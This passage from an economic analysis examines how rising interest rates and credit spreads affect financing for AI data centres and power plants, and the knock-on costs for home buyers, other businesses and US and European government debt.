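Suppose such a guarantee lets a developer borrow $10 billion at 7% instead of 10%. The developer saves $300 million a year, six times what a half-point rise in the safe rate would cost. The guarantee shifts the risk to Nvidia, which would probably have to pay just when demand for its chips was falling.

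Developers without a strong tenant or guarantor need lenders willing to take more risk, and some of those lenders have less money to offer. Yicai reports that business development companies, funds that lend to smaller and riskier businesses, have fallen in price and that investors have been withdrawing money from them. The Bank of England warns that weaker borrowers face higher refinancing costs.

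Power plants should be especially sensitive to interest rates. The Ohio campus's rent is guaranteed, but SB Energy said in filings read by Cape Fear Advisors that it had no agreement with any government body on funding for the power plants. The Federal Reserve estimates that the largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion in exposure to AI construction. That total combines utilities with technology companies and developers, so it doesn't show whether power companies are struggling to borrow.

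### Why projects are late

Many data centres are behind schedule, but finance doesn't seem to be the main reason. In July, a Network World headline warned that up to half of the capacity planned for 2026 could be late (Patrizio, 2026). ProLift, which moves heavy equipment, reported in October that nearly half of planned US data centres had been delayed or cancelled (*Tech companies need more data centers*, 2026). It attributed this to shortages of power and equipment and to regulatory problems. According to Stacker's version of the article, industrial supply chains have replaced chips as the main bottleneck.

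This does not mean that construction has halved, because developers often propose more sites than they expect to build, and "delayed" covers both projects that are three months late and projects that will never open. ProLift also works for the industry it describes.

Borrowing costs could contribute to a delay even when the builder gives another explanation. Microsoft blamed other companies for delivering capacity late, and some of those companies may have been late because they couldn't borrow cheaply enough. The available figures don't separate such delays from those caused by the late arrival of an electrical transformer.

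Shortages also make the effect of interest rates hard to see. Suppose developers want to build 100 data centres but can get electrical equipment for only 60. If higher rates lead them to cancel 20 projects, 80 remain and 60 still get built. The number of projects waiting for equipment falls from 40 to 20, but construction doesn't slow unless developers cancel more than 40. Steady construction in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that higher rates wouldn't slow AI companies' building if equipment were plentiful.

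Delays in turn increase the cost of finance. If a developer borrows $10 billion to build a data centre that then waits a year for power, it pays $800 million in interest at a rate of 8% while earning no rent. Raising the rate to 9% would add $100 million, an eighth of what the developer pays in interest because of the delay.

### Two forecasts from August

Matt King of Satori Insights predicted that rising yields would eventually stop the borrowing that was pushing them up, once the large technology companies had used up their cash and turned to credit. Real yields have kept rising and Alphabet is spending more cash than it brings in, which is consistent with the first part of his forecast. But borrowing has continued, and investment is still growing.

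It is less clear whether yields have reached the 3% to 4% range in which Ashok Bhatia of Neuberger expected US growth to suffer. When Robertson quoted Bhatia, Bhatia said yields were still below that range, although the thirty-year real yield was already around 3%. Bhatia may have meant the ten-year yield, which was then about 2.4% and reached 2.95% on 3 December, just below the range. AI investment is also a poor test of Bhatia's forecast, because AI companies can keep building while higher rates slow the rest of the economy.

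Share prices support King's argument more than spending does, since chipmakers' shares fell sharply in August and technology shares fell again during the October scare. But the scare had more to do with doubts about revenue than with interest rates. Around the same time, ifeng reported that central bankers from several large economies had warned that even a small cut to forecasts of AI profits could cause serious market turmoil.

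The last period of rising rates gives reason to doubt that construction will slow soon. US business investment kept growing in 2022 and 2023 while the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate steeply. Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* (2026) says people attribute this to AI investment. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the spending on AI data centres came later. The precedent may not hold now, because the largest builders had plenty of cash and little need to borrow during those rate rises, which is no longer true of some of them.

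Economists also disagree about whether a fall in confidence would do much damage. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, saw little evidence of financial fragility large enough to matter to the whole economy. But when the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 people in financial markets in September and October, 87% named AI as an important risk to the financial system, up from 50% in its May survey. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr warned that losses could spread faster because it is hard to know who would bear them.

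If King is right, a rise in credit spreads may hurt AI construction more than a rise in TIPS yields. Spreads on most corporate bonds are still low, so they could widen a lot. A builder that can now borrow at one percentage point above the Treasury yield would pay two points more if its spread tripled, even if the Treasury yield didn't change.

### Who else pays

AI companies account for a large share of the recent growth in bond borrowing. Companies, banks and governments raised $6.61 trillion from bonds in the first ten months of 2026, 15% more than a year earlier, according to 金融界. Cloud companies and data-centre developers accounted for about a third of the increase, twice as much as governments did. But the total is too small to include most of the bonds that governments sell at auction, so it understates government borrowing.

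Home buyers are less able than AI companies to absorb higher interest rates. On a $400,000 thirty-year mortgage, an increase in the rate from 6.5% to 7.5% raises the monthly payment from about $2,530 to $2,800. AI companies can cover higher interest costs by cutting dividends, or accept them because they expect AI to double their revenue, but most households have neither option. In November the Federal Reserve described the US housing market as slow. High prices relative to rents are probably part of the reason, so higher rates may not explain all of the weakness.

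Other companies may also be borrowing less. The Federal Reserve found that total business debt was still falling relative to GDP despite heavy borrowing by AI companies, so the debt of other businesses must have fallen even faster relative to GDP. AI borrowers could have crowded out these businesses, or the businesses might have had fewer projects worth financing.

How much higher interest rates cost a government depends on how much debt it has to refinance. US federal debt passed $40 trillion in 2026, and the government already spends more on interest than on defence, according to Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*. If the interest rate on all that debt eventually rose by one percentage point, it would add about $400 billion a year in interest, though part of that would go to the government's own agencies. An AI boom would also raise tax revenue, which could cover some or all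 of the extra interest.

Europe could pay the higher rates without getting the extra growth. Silicon Continent, a blog on the European economy, makes this argument using the asset-market model that Auclert and colleagues presented at Jackson Hole. To keep its debt steady relative to GDP, a government needs a budget surplus, before interest payments, of roughly

surplus as a share of GDP = (debt / GDP) × (r − g),

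where *r* is the interest rate on its debt and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. If AI raises both by one percentage point, the required surplus doesn't change. If investors can lend anywhere, an American boom also raises *r* in Europe, but *g* rises only if European companies use AI productively.

Auclert and colleagues estimate that slower productivity growth since the 1950s lowered the long-run real rate by 1.18 percentage points. If AI reversed that slowdown in the United States, but Europe got the higher rate without the faster growth, France, with debt of 113% of GDP, would need to raise taxes or cut spending by about 1.3% of GDP. Italy, with debt of 135%, would need to do so by about 1.6%.

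Borrowing already costs more in Europe, but AI is only one of the causes. Others include government deficits, which were heading for 5% of GDP in France and 4% in Britain in 2026, and higher energy prices caused by the wars in Iran and Ukraine. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in October that France would have to solve its problems mainly through its own budget, according to ifeng.

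Higher interest rates raise governments' interest payments gradually. A government that refinances an eighth of its debt each year would pay half of the extra interest after four years and all of it after eight. European countries therefore have some time to benefit from AI before they pay the full extra interest.
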